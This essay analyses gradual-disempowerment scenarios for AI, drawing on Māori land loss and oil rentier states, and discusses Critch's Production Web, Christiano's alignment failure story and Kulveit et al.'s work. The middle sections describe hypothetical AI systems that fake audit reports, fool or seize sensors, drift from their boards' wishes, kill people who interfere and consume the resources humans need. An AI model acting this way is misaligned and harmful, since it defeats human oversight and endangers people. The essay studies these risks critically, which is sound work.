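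The largest purchase was Kemp's Deed of June 1848, under which the Crown paid the South Island tribe Ngāi Tahu £2,000. The Crown believed it had bought 20 million acres, which matches Clarke's figure of over 30 percent of New Zealand. But the boundaries were vague, and Ngāi Tahu's *Kemp's Deed, 1848* (2017) gives the area as 13,551,400 acres, or about a fifth of the country. The Crown set aside 6,359 acres of this land for the tribe. During these years the Crown also negotiated over Ngāi Tahu land with Ngāti Toa, a northern tribe that had invaded the South Island in the Musket Wars, according to Christchurch City Libraries' *Te Kerēme*.

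A year later the Crown wanted the harbour at Port Cooper. The chief Tiemi Nohomutu asked for £2 million and large reserves. The Crown's commissioner threatened that the tribe would lose all claim to reserves if it refused, and got 65,000 acres for £200, as Ngāi Tahu's *Whāia te ara o te Kareao* recounts.

In 1840 there was one settler for every 40 Māori, and by 1860 there were as many settlers as Māori. Pool and Kukutai write that 65 percent of the land had passed out of Māori ownership by then. Māori therefore lost most of their land before the main wars, through sales that looked legal and often came with promises the Crown didn't keep.

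The government turned to large-scale force after Māori began to refuse land sales collectively. In 1858 several North Island tribes tried to solve their collective action problem by choosing a king, partly to stop further sales. In July 1863 the government invaded Waikato, the heartland of the king's movement. That December the New Zealand Settlements Act allowed it to confiscate the land of tribes it considered to be in rebellion. According to Meeting Place's *Raupatu and Remembrance* (2019), ministers had planned the confiscation before the invasion and expected to pay for the war by selling the land.

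The government confiscated more than 3.4 million acres, about 5 percent of the country, including land belonging to people who had fought on its side. Thomas Russell and Frederick Whitaker, who had promoted the policy while in government, personally acquired many of the Waikato lands. This was close to regulatory capture, though Clarke didn't list that among the mechanisms at work in New Zealand.

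Clarke's account stops in 1872, as the wars were ending, but Māori continued to lose land through the courts. From 1865 the Native Land Court converted tribal land into titles that named individual owners, at first no more than ten for each block. Those owners could sell land that a whole community lived on, and some who had fallen into debt did. After the law changed in 1873 to record every owner, government agents bought up individual shares, had the court split off the Crown's portion, and then often began buying shares in what was left. Owners who wanted to keep a block together had little power to stop the others from selling. By 1920 Māori still owned about 8 percent of New Zealand, according to Tupu.nz's *Mā te whenua e whanake ai te whānau*.

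### How far the comparison with AI goes

Rohin Shah called the New Zealand example "a surprisingly good fit" for the failure Clarke had in mind. The two cases are closely alike in some ways. Māori gained a lot from trade at first, and for about two decades after 1840 they produced much of the country's export income and fed towns such as Auckland. Someone who judged colonisation by income in 1850 might have thought it was going well. The balance of numbers between Māori and settlers also shifted within a single generation. The balance between people and AI systems could shift faster, since a company can copy a program in far less time than a family took to sail from Britain.

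The settlers, though, had the backing of a state whose army and treasury Māori had never controlled. AI systems start out on machines that people own, under laws that people write, so they would first have to acquire what the settlers brought with them. The settlers also all largely wanted land, which they could gain only if Māori lost it. Christiano's Part I describes many separate systems with different goals, in an economy that may keep growing for everyone. New Zealand looks more like one group of people using a new source of power against another, so it may be a better precedent for a government or company that controls advanced AI than for AI systems that nobody controls.

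Disease has no obvious counterpart in Clarke's scenario. Pool and Kukutai attribute perhaps 700 of the roughly 4,000 Māori deaths a year between 1810 and 1840 to war, directly or indirectly, and name introduced disease as the main cause of population change in this period. The Māori population fell to about 60,000 by 1858 and to its low of about 42,000 in 1896. Without the epidemics, Māori would have outnumbered the settlers for longer and been harder to defeat, so the case probably overstates the effect of competition and broken agreements alone.

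Māori also recovered part of what they had lost. Their population grew again in the twentieth century. Ngāi Tahu first set out their grievances in 1849, and in 1944 Parliament awarded them £300,000, less than the £354,000 that a commission had suggested two decades earlier, as Te Ara's *The Ngāi Tahu claim* recounts. They reached another settlement in 1998. In 1975 the government set up the Waitangi Tribunal to look into breaches of the treaty, and since 1985 it has been able to examine claims going back to 1840. Some tribes have recovered land. But Meeting Place estimated in 2018 that settlements typically came to only 1 or 2 percent of the unimproved value of what the Crown had taken.

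Māori won these remedies by petitioning, marching and arguing in court, but a parliament in which they were a minority made the decisions. They could no longer reverse the outcome themselves, though they still had some power to persuade those who could. People in an AI-run economy could do the same only if the systems in charge, or their owners, had some reason to respond to them.

### What two chosen cases can prove

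Clarke got the idea for the New Zealand example from Daniel Kokotajlo's work on how the conquistadors took over parts of the Americas, then looked for a more gradual takeover. Choosing a case because of how it ended is a reasonable way to find out whether something can happen, and one clear example is enough to refute the claim that people always correct course in time.

Clarke's examples can't show how often societies fail under strong competitive pressure of this kind. If the two lasting losses were the only failures, the failure rate would be 50 percent if societies had faced such pressure four times, but 1 percent if they had faced it 200 times. The examples fit both possibilities equally well.

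Japan is an obvious place to start looking for cases that ended differently. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and its rival domains bought Western guns and used them in a civil war. Within a few decades Japan had a modern army and a central government of its own, and it never became a colony.

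## The Production Web, a story of firms that trade without people

When farmers displaced foragers and settlers displaced Māori, the winners were people. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a competition that people could lose to companies. "Multipolar" means that power lies with many actors instead of one. Critch's main story, the Production Web, ends in human extinction, although nobody intends it.

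### How the web forms

Several technology companies start selling rival "management assistants". The software analyzes a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find they can let it manage their staff directly, and it even settles some conflicts between employees. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind their competitors, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes including chief executives.

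The most automated firms negotiate faster and handle more deals at once, so they increasingly trade with one another. Some supply materials, property, construction or power, and others have robots that can build almost anything. Together they can keep operating without outside input. Critch calls this group the production web. One of the firms develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the web's human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

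Few people have reason to complain, because goods are cheap and plentiful. The firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the records they need for an audit. American courts can't help much either, because they judge competition cases by harm to consumers (the consumer welfare standard), and consumers are getting excellent deals. Even the firms' directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them quiet.

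Eventually everyone agrees that the firms' goals don't include the long-term survival of humans. By then their facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people rely on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or ruin the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

Most of Clarke's mechanisms appear here. Competition spreads the software, cheap goods create genuine ambiguity, and dependency and well-defended facilities prevent a late correction. The last step also needs a reason for the firms to keep producing when their owners are dying, which competition doesn't obviously supply. Critch wrote that the firms' true objectives were opaque products of training, adjusted to yield productive business practices. His critics later focused on this point.

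### A process that doesn't depend on who takes part

Critch retold the story several times, changing some of the parts but not the ending. In his second version, engineers automate their own work first and management software comes later. In the third, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand regular reports on what the firms spend and how that spending benefits society. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then follow them or lose importance. People ask their governments to shut the Production Web down, but no government can do it without a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. In a faster version, which takes little more than a year, the automated companies give homeowners cars and yachts so they won't support regulation.

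He called such a process a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. It is robust because it recovers from disturbances, and agent-agnostic because it continues no matter which actors carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

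Critch thought that a robust process probably has a control loop, which corrects deviations as a thermostat does. In the Production Web, competition is the control loop. When one firm is slow to automate, faster rivals take its orders, and the economy ends up about as automated as it would have been anyway. So he thought aligning or shutting down a single firm's AI would not be enough, and he also wanted measures to reduce the pressure on every firm at once. He didn't think all such processes were bad, and he supported a proposal to have regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

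### How quickly growth changes who produces what

Suppose AI-run firms make 5 percent of all output and grow 20 percent a year, while other firms grow 3 percent. At the start, the AI-run firms produce 1/19 as much as the others. Each year multiplies that ratio by 1.20/1.03, or about 1.165, so the two groups draw level after *t* years, when

1.165^*t* = 19, which gives *t* = ln 19 / ln 1.165 ≈ 19.3.

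The result is very sensitive to the difference in growth. In the table, the other firms always grow 3 percent a year.

| Yearly growth of AI-run firms | Years to reach half of output | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 153 | 267 |
| 10% | 45 | 78 |
| 20% | 19 | 34 |
| 40% | 10 | 17 |

The other firms never shrink. Their output rises by about 77 percent during the 19 years in which their share falls from 95 to 50 percent, so they would see little cause for alarm in their own accounts.

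Suppose that 20 equal firms make up the original 5 percent, and a government closes one of them. The AI-run firms still reach half of output, about four months later. If the government closes ten, the delay is four and a half years. If a measure instead cuts every firm's annual growth from 20 to 10 percent, the delay is about 25 years, which shows why Critch preferred to act on the whole process.

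Shortages could narrow the gap without any policy. To grow 20 percent a year for 19 years, the AI-run firms would have to increase their output more than 30-fold, and they might run short of chips, electricity or land long before that. A tax could also narrow it. If the firms grow by reinvesting all their profits, a tax of 50 percent on profits would cut their growth from 20 to 10 percent a year, and a tax of 85 percent would cut it to 3 percent. But a country that imposed such a tax alone might lose the firms to a neighbour, as in Critch's third version. Other firms could also catch up by adopting the same software, but then they would be AI-run as well.

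### Who would buy the output?

Critch credited an earlier account of an economy without people to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. Then an automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each step makes business sense, but by the end the company serves none of the purposes people had for it.

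In his simplest example, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade indefinitely without a human customer. But Alexander doubted that a whole economy would end up like this. He argued that the first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that benefits no one. He also thought ownership should eventually lead back to humans as "stockholders of last resort".

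The remaining possibility was accidents. Alexander mentioned two pricing algorithms that had pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. He also worried that small errors could build up when companies own companies that own other companies. If each of 100 layers served the one before it 99 percent faithfully, and the errors multiplied, the last would be only about 37 percent faithful to the people at the start. Errors multiply like this only if nobody notices and corrects them. Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably transform the world before such an economy could develop.

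### Where would shareholders lose?

Paul Christiano raised a similar objection with Critch in the comments under the Production Web post. He agreed that competition would make firms automate and invest as efficiently as they could. But a firm whose AI is really trying to help its owners, he argued, can do this and still hand over the proceeds when they ask. He asked at what point the owners would stop getting them. If an aligned AI chief executive saw that the firms were heading for disaster, it could tell the board. If food or oxygen became scarce, it would work as hard to secure them as it does to get electricity for its factories.

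Christiano also argued that looking after people would put a firm at only a tiny disadvantage. Someone who saves 95 percent of their income when the average is 99 percent does fall behind, but he estimated that the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before that person's share fell by about half. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is closer to a third, which makes his point stronger.)

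Competition could remove people from most jobs within decades and still take centuries to remove their income as owners. Suppose every firm is automated, and firms that pay their owners nothing grow 20 percent a year while those that pay out a twentieth of their profits grow 19 percent. If the firms that pay nothing start with 5 percent of output, they need about 350 years to reach half.

Critch replied that the loss would come through weaker oversight. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its course. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board asks for fewer of them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. No board wants to be the only one that keeps the meetings, which is another collective action problem, and competition law may make it harder for the firms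 to agree to keep them.

He gave at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would relax their control over AI in this way until humans died out this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single power.

Christiano doubted that this was a failure of cooperation between well-behaved machines. He thought an AI that keeps a board content with each decision, while moving further from what the board really wants, is a central example of a misaligned system. Critch saw alignment as a matter of degree, and expected firms to use AI once it was reliable enough to give them an advantage, which could be well before it was reliable enough to keep everyone safe.

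The two could have settled part of this by estimating how much oversight slows a firm's growth, but neither did. If regular board meetings reduce growth from 20 to 10 percent a year, firms that drop the meetings go from 5 percent of output to half in about 34 years. If the meetings reduce growth only from 20 to 19 percent, the same change takes about 350 years.

Critch also suggested that the productive parts of different societies would cooperate with one another better than the societies as a whole could. Christiano asked for a concrete case. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, so competition should eliminate companies that give their methods away. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but such a deal doesn't explain why their owners would end up with nothing.

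Another commenter, Carl Shulman, thought governments would intervene. The United States, its allies and China produced about two-fifths of the world's output and had a larger share of its AI and computing industries. They had regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing extinction, and he expected aligned AI advisers to warn them in time. He admitted that America and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with such advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't.

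Christiano showed that competition alone is not enough to produce Critch's ending. The AI systems must also fail to serve their owners, or the owners must give up the means of checking them. Critch gave a believable reason why sensible owners might give up those means. Christiano's objection also applies only to people who own something. Workers without shares could lose their income in the Production Web even if every firm served its shareholders perfectly.

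### A version in which every machine is misaligned

Christiano published his own story soon afterwards. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), people hand factories, investment and defence to machine learning systems until they can no longer judge the systems' plans. They judge results instead, such as the balance in an account or the outcome of a war game.

Early failures are easy to understand. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after making sure the city's communications will report that all is well. People respond sensibly by adding penalties for fraud discovered later, more cameras, and auditors to check the auditors. These measures work for years, and people become healthier, richer and better educated.

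But each measure trains the systems to prevent *reports* of trouble, which prevents trouble itself only as long as people can still build sensors that the machines can't fool. People could in principle shut everything down, but as in Christiano's earlier story, any country that did so alone would lose too much. People also stop listening to warnings because they can no longer tell which are real. In the end the machines seize or destroy the sensors, send themselves reports that everything is perfect, and stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

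Competition also plays a large part here, but Christiano told readers that every machine in the story was misaligned, and that none was trying to help people but being blocked by the others. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the two stories together, thought each was plausible only if both coordination and alignment failed.

In Christiano's story, alignment was harder, society handled AI more competently, and the outcome was worse than he expected. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count and didn't offer it as a forecast. He imagined the world going from slightly strange to unrecognisable in about three years, and thought slower progress would make the story much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

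### Efficiency and the power to refuse

Christiano's calculation about saving treats people's place in the future as a share of wealth. In March 2026 another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, argued that this kind of economic reasoning tends to overlook autonomy, roughly the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others turn against you. Autonomy is easy to overlook because its value appears mostly in the worst case, while gains from efficiency appear quickly and can be measured. Ngo thought that political power depends on what would happen in that worst case.

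Free trade was one of his examples. Americans got cheaper goods when manufacturing moved abroad, but even most of the US military's supply chains came to depend on Chinese production. That dependence does little harm in an ordinary year, but in a conflict the harm could outweigh all the savings.

He made a similar argument about a land value tax, which many economists favour because it encourages productive use. A group running a community centre would owe as much tax as a business on the same plot, so it would have to earn more money or leave. The group would lose some freedom to do things that don't make money, much as the boards in Critch's story lose the freedom to hold meetings.

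Commenters replied that economists have studied threats, commitments and national identity for decades. Ngo's list of economic ideas about AI included paying AI systems to cooperate with humans, but he left most of the criticism of them to his readers. He also acknowledged that forecasters who relied on economics had predicted the spread of AI and the investment boom around it well.

Even so, Ngo's argument shows that the 350-year figure depends on the firms honouring their owners' claims throughout. Once a firm can safely refuse to pay its owners, losing market share slowly no longer protects them. He gave no reason to think that AI-run firms would refuse, so his point strengthens Critch's case only if people have already lost the power to enforce their claims.

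### How much firms let AI decide

In the countries for which the OECD has data, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). These figures don't distinguish firms that use AI to edit e-mails from firms that let AI choose their suppliers.

For *Humans in the Loop*, the MIT researchers Ben Armstrong and Julie Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies in health care and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. They interviewed managers, workers and the people building the tools. Across these companies, workers were moving from carrying out tasks to supervising them. At the Mass General Brigham hospitals, software drafted replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit. At the investment firm MFS, software drafted proposals to new clients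 from material the firm had already approved.

Armstrong and Shah list 14 early uses. The software could handle requests without an employee in only two of them: routine questions from staff to the personnel department and routine inquiries from customers. Harder questions still went to a person. The companies were automating particular tasks, and none of them handed over the running of a business.

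The study is also evidence against a strong control loop, at least so far. Armstrong and Shah found that organisations differed widely in how they chose to use the technology, and concluded that employers had a good deal of freedom. If competition had been as relentless as in Critch's story, rivals would have had to make similar choices. But the study covers roughly the first three years after ChatGPT appeared, and many of the uses it describes are simpler than what AI agents can do now.

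Fortune (2025) reported in December that only 6 percent of more than 600 technology leaders fully trusted AI agents to run essential business processes from start to finish. Another 43 percent trusted them only with routine operational tasks. Yet 86 percent said their companies planned to invest more in agents over the next two years. A study described by The Decoder found that agents already at work in companies were far more restrained than those in academic papers. In a 2026 Deloitte survey, 60 percent of executives said they regularly used AI to support their decisions.

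AI that only supports a decision can still shape it a great deal. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a recruiter who makes the final choice from a shortlist drawn up by AI, but never sees the candidates it left out. Users who have to approve an agent's actions again and again may also pay less attention each time, according to an August paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi cited in EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), which reported the MIT study in October. A firm could therefore report that a person approves every decision even if hardly anyone examines them.

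Firms that have gone further are already changing how they work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, interviewed people at 58 of its business customers for *Working with AI* (2026). The interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it. These companies had chosen to buy Claude, so they are probably keener on AI than most. A company that has reorganised this way would find it harder to go back to working without AI than one that only uses it to write drafts.

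Anthropic's offices come closest to the situation in Critch's reply. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and the whole week if that output doubled. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

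In Critch's story, this kind of waiting leads company boards to give up their meetings. Anthropic sells these agents and uses them far more than an ordinary company does, so its figures are weak evidence about business in general. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work, which lets them keep some oversight without reading everything.

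## Oil states and governments that do not need their citizens' work

Carl Shulman expected governments to stop anything like the Production Web before it killed people. He assumed that they would still have a reason to protect their citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that much of this reason comes from governments' need for people's work, taxes and military service, and that AI could remove that need.

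They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As the systems come to need people less, people lose both kinds of control.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
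5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they fail together, people could lose the power to command resources or affect events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Christiano and Critch had already made several of these points. Kulveit and colleagues mainly add a distinction between explicit and implicit control. Explicit control is what people do to steer an institution on purpose, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit control requires no such intention. For example, a ruler who wants a strong army has to keep his subjects healthy enough to fight, whether or not he cares about their health. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. One of their examples is South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed skilled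 workers, so they invested in schools. Both countries became democracies within about two generations.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for giving AI agents an identity that courts can recognise, answers this worry by saying that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections might continue, but doubt how much a vote would achieve if politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Governments that ignore an election result also risk strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who won't fire on a crowd, but these are risks only while the state needs people.

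### Taxes, soldiers and laws

Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways in which a state could stop needing its citizens. If AI systems produce most of the wealth, they generate most of the tax revenue, and the government has less reason to help people become productive. If machines do the work of police and soldiers, the government no longer has to worry that its forces might refuse orders. And if AI drafts and interprets the law, officials have less room to use judgment, and citizens may find the law too complicated to use without AI.

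The security forces offer some early evidence. A column in GeekWire points out that a dictatorship once needed armies of informants to watch everyone, and that AI makes surveillance very cheap. The column cites a study of China by Martin Beraja and colleagues in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. The purchases reduced later unrest, and the companies that won the contracts went on to develop more new software, so protests helped to improve the tools for preventing later ones.

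Governments have ordinary reasons to automate. They fear falling behind rival states, and software costs less than staff. An AI official that works as intended also won't take bribes, build its own following or object on principle. The first results could be lower crime, less petty corruption and better services, so people might reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections that might let the economy, the state and culture correct one another can also spread harm between them. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one area can also create a problem in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income out of taxes on AI. Citizens would lose the leverage they had from funding the state, and the state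 would gain leverage over them because it could threaten to stop paying. If they also asked the state to protect them from AI propaganda, it would gain more control over what they hear.

Tom Davidson, who studies the risk that AI will help small groups seize power, was not convinced. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argued that people would keep their wealth and could use it to influence culture and the state. In the comments, one of the paper's authors objected that he had ignored how losses in one system cause losses in another. The author worried most that people would come to believe they should hand power to AI as quickly as possible. Davidson asked why the economy, culture and the state, if all three start out serving people, wouldn't help keep one another that way. He accepted that ordinary competition might push culture towards a handover even if people kept their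 wealth, but thought this would lead to disaster only if the AI systems were badly enough misaligned.

### What oil does to a government

Oil states are the closest real test of how governments treat citizens whose work they don't need, because much of their income doesn't depend on what most citizens do. Political scientists call them rentier states. In the theory that Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed in the 1980s, a government that taxes its people needs them to pay, and they can ask for a say in return. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so fewer people ask how it spends the money. It can also buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and pay for more police to control everyone else.

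This political theory is separate from the "resource curse", which usually refers to the claim that resource wealth slows economic growth. The economist Paul Krugman calls that claim familiar but controversial. A country could have either problem without the other.

Michael Ross tested the political theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries whose oil exports were larger relative to their economies tended to have lower democracy scores five years later, even after he allowed for income and earlier scores. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: low taxes and patronage, spending on repression, and the slow growth of the educated, specialised workforce that often demands political rights.

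But comparisons between countries can mislead, because countries such as Kuwait and Denmark differ in much more than oil. Measuring oil as a share of the economy can also mislead. If a country earns $10 billion from oil and $90 billion from everything else, oil makes up 10 percent of its economy. If an autocrat's bad policies then halve the other income, oil's share rises to 18 percent, even though the country earns no more from oil. Autocracy could therefore cause dependence on oil, rather than the other way round.

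Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid both problems by following countries over time, using data from as early as 1800. If the theory is right, a country should become less democratic as it relies more on resources, or at least make less democratic progress than similar countries without them. They found no such tendency, and many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

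Andersen and Ross replied that the harm began only in the 1970s. Before that, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry as prices soared, and the money went to the rulers. A test that assumes oil had the same effect in 1900 as in 1990 can miss this change. When they looked at the later period separately, they found that oil-rich autocracies had become less likely to turn into democracies. In a 2015 review of the research, Ross concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer, which is a narrower claim than that oil turns democracies into autocracies.

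The timing fits the rentier theory, since only money that a ruler receives can free him from depending on his subjects. It also complicates the comparison with AI, because if private companies keep most of the profits, the government gets only what it can tax and may come to depend on those companies rather than on its citizens.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway struck oil in 1969 and has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays that applies the oil comparison to AI, attributes this to institutions that Norway already had. The country had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press. By early 2025 its oil fund held about $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian.

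Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who compared countries that discovered oil with weighted combinations of similar countries that didn't. Most became less democratic after the discovery, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Having democratic institutions before oil does seem to help, though it may not be essential. Venezuela was already a major oil exporter when it became a democracy in 1958, and it stayed democratic for about four decades.

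The share of a government's revenue that comes from resources doesn't by itself determine how it treats its people. Oil brings in about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, and mining brings in about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. Yet almost three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Congo's government has far less money per person.

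Norway is also a milder test than it looks, because about 70 percent of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, much of it from people's work and spending. Its institutions have managed a huge windfall, but they have never had to restrain a government that did not need its people.

An oil state can be generous for reasons other than democracy. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog (2023), whom Drago and Laine also cite, compared two autocracies that each took in slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the rate fell only from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept the oil money.

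Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they fear a revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970 during a rebellion. His subjects had influence because they could threaten him, even though he hardly needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would remove this kind of influence too, since a state with good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it grew.

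### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for the incentives that would follow if AI could do nearly all work. Governments and companies invest in people partly because they expect a return, as when a state pays for schools and later taxes the graduates. Once the money comes from AI, that return disappears. Drago and Laine fear that governments would then neglect most people, and that any country that taxed its AI companies to support everyone could fall behind countries that didn't.

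A simple calculation suggests that AI could weaken the incentive more than oil does. If each dollar a government spends on schools adds $4 to pupils' later earnings, and it taxes earnings at 30 percent, it gets $1.20 back. Finding oil doesn't change that return. A ruler with oil money can afford to give up the extra 20 cents, and may want to if educated people are harder to control, but doing so still loses him money. If AI halves the value of what the pupils learn, the government gets back only 60 cents. A ruler who cares only about revenue would then close the schools, even though each dollar spent would have raised the pupils' earnings by $2.

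Drago and Laine add that oil runs out, which gives a country such as Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states also need human officials and soldiers. To tell whether the curse is taking hold, Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. In 2022, taxes on all companies provided 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil provides about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. The closer AI companies' share gets to the Saudi figure, the less a government needs its citizens' taxes.

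The comparison has weak points. An oil field keeps its value with little effort from its owner, but an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals. Competition could also pass much of the gain on to customers. Rich democracies would start out more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on how voters may respond to AI, argues that people shut out of a booming economy would be furious and might prevent the boom. If so, they would be acting while the state still needed their work, when they have the most power.

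### Local politics and token taxes

The economist Roger Myerson, who won the Nobel Prize for his work on how rules shape behaviour, came to a related worry by thinking about jobs. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), he wrote that the pandemic separated "networkers", who could work from home over the internet, from "caretakers", who had to be there in person. Networkers receive information, apply what they know and send out more information, and generative AI learns to do the same.

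Myerson thinks the growth of this kind of work in the twentieth century created a large, educated middle class and may have helped democracy to spread. AI could reverse this by pushing people back towards caretaking jobs and leaving fewer people to direct larger organisations. He therefore wants societies to strengthen the local foundations of their political institutions. He believes local democracy holds national democracies together, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Conversation with Roger Myerson* (2025). In earlier work he argued that local office lets politicians earn a reputation for good government before they seek national power, which gives voters credible alternatives to their national leaders.

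This could help preserve explicit control, but it wouldn't restore the state's need for people. A mayor whose budget comes from a national tax on AI would depend on whoever collects the tax. Myerson also suggests taxing AI to subsidise education, because people will have less reason to study if employers pay less for human intelligence.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a particular tax of this kind. It would fall on tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. They start from a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of the whole economy. If workers receive a share *s* of all income, the limit is

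*s* / (1 + ε*s*),

where ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. In the United States, *s* has been around 60 percent for over a century. With ε at 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, the limit is 46 percent of the economy. It falls to 26 percent if workers' share drops to 30 percent, and to less than 10 percent if their share drops to 10 percent.

Under a 10 percent token tax, a company that sold a dollar's worth of tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final use, so an AI service that one business sells to another would be exempt. Each country would tax the tokens used there, so countries without their own AI companies would get a share of the revenue. Cloud providers would check the token count from outside the model. If that failed, they would charge a rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the system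 itself. Irwin and colleagues describe models run on users' own machines as an unsolved problem, and leave the tax's wider economic effects for later research.

The exemption for business use would matter a lot in an economy like Critch's, where automated firms mostly trade with one another. Irwin and colleagues designed the tax for an earlier stage, when people are still the main consumers. Even at that stage, a government that relied on token taxes would be a rentier state with a new source of revenue. The tax would protect its budget but give it no reason to listen to its citizens.

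Irwin and colleagues see part of this danger, and want governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive. But they overstate the lesson from oil when they include Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Davidson suggested a different use for taxes on AI. The state could give everyone money that they had to invest and let them spend only the returns, so their income wouldn't depend on a new political decision each year.

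### Who would still be in charge

Davidson agreed that governments might stop serving most of their citizens, but he thought this would concentrate power in a few people rather than take it from everyone. The leading states and AI companies are run by perhaps a few dozen people. If their AI systems did what they intended, these people could get honest warnings that they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to make a deal with each other. He guessed that a future in which AI is aligned and everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

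Jan Kulveit replied that being formally in charge is different from having power. Britain still collects customs duties in the King's name, but the King no longer sets the duties or spends the money, as kings once did. Kulveit expected a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than its head, who would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If they served a president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and both citizens and the rest of the state would fight it.

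A commenter objected that kings hadn't lost power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne when he challenged Parliament again. On this reading, the monarchy's history looks more like an open takeover than gradual disempowerment. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't notice that the AI systems had stopped serving them and change the systems' goals.

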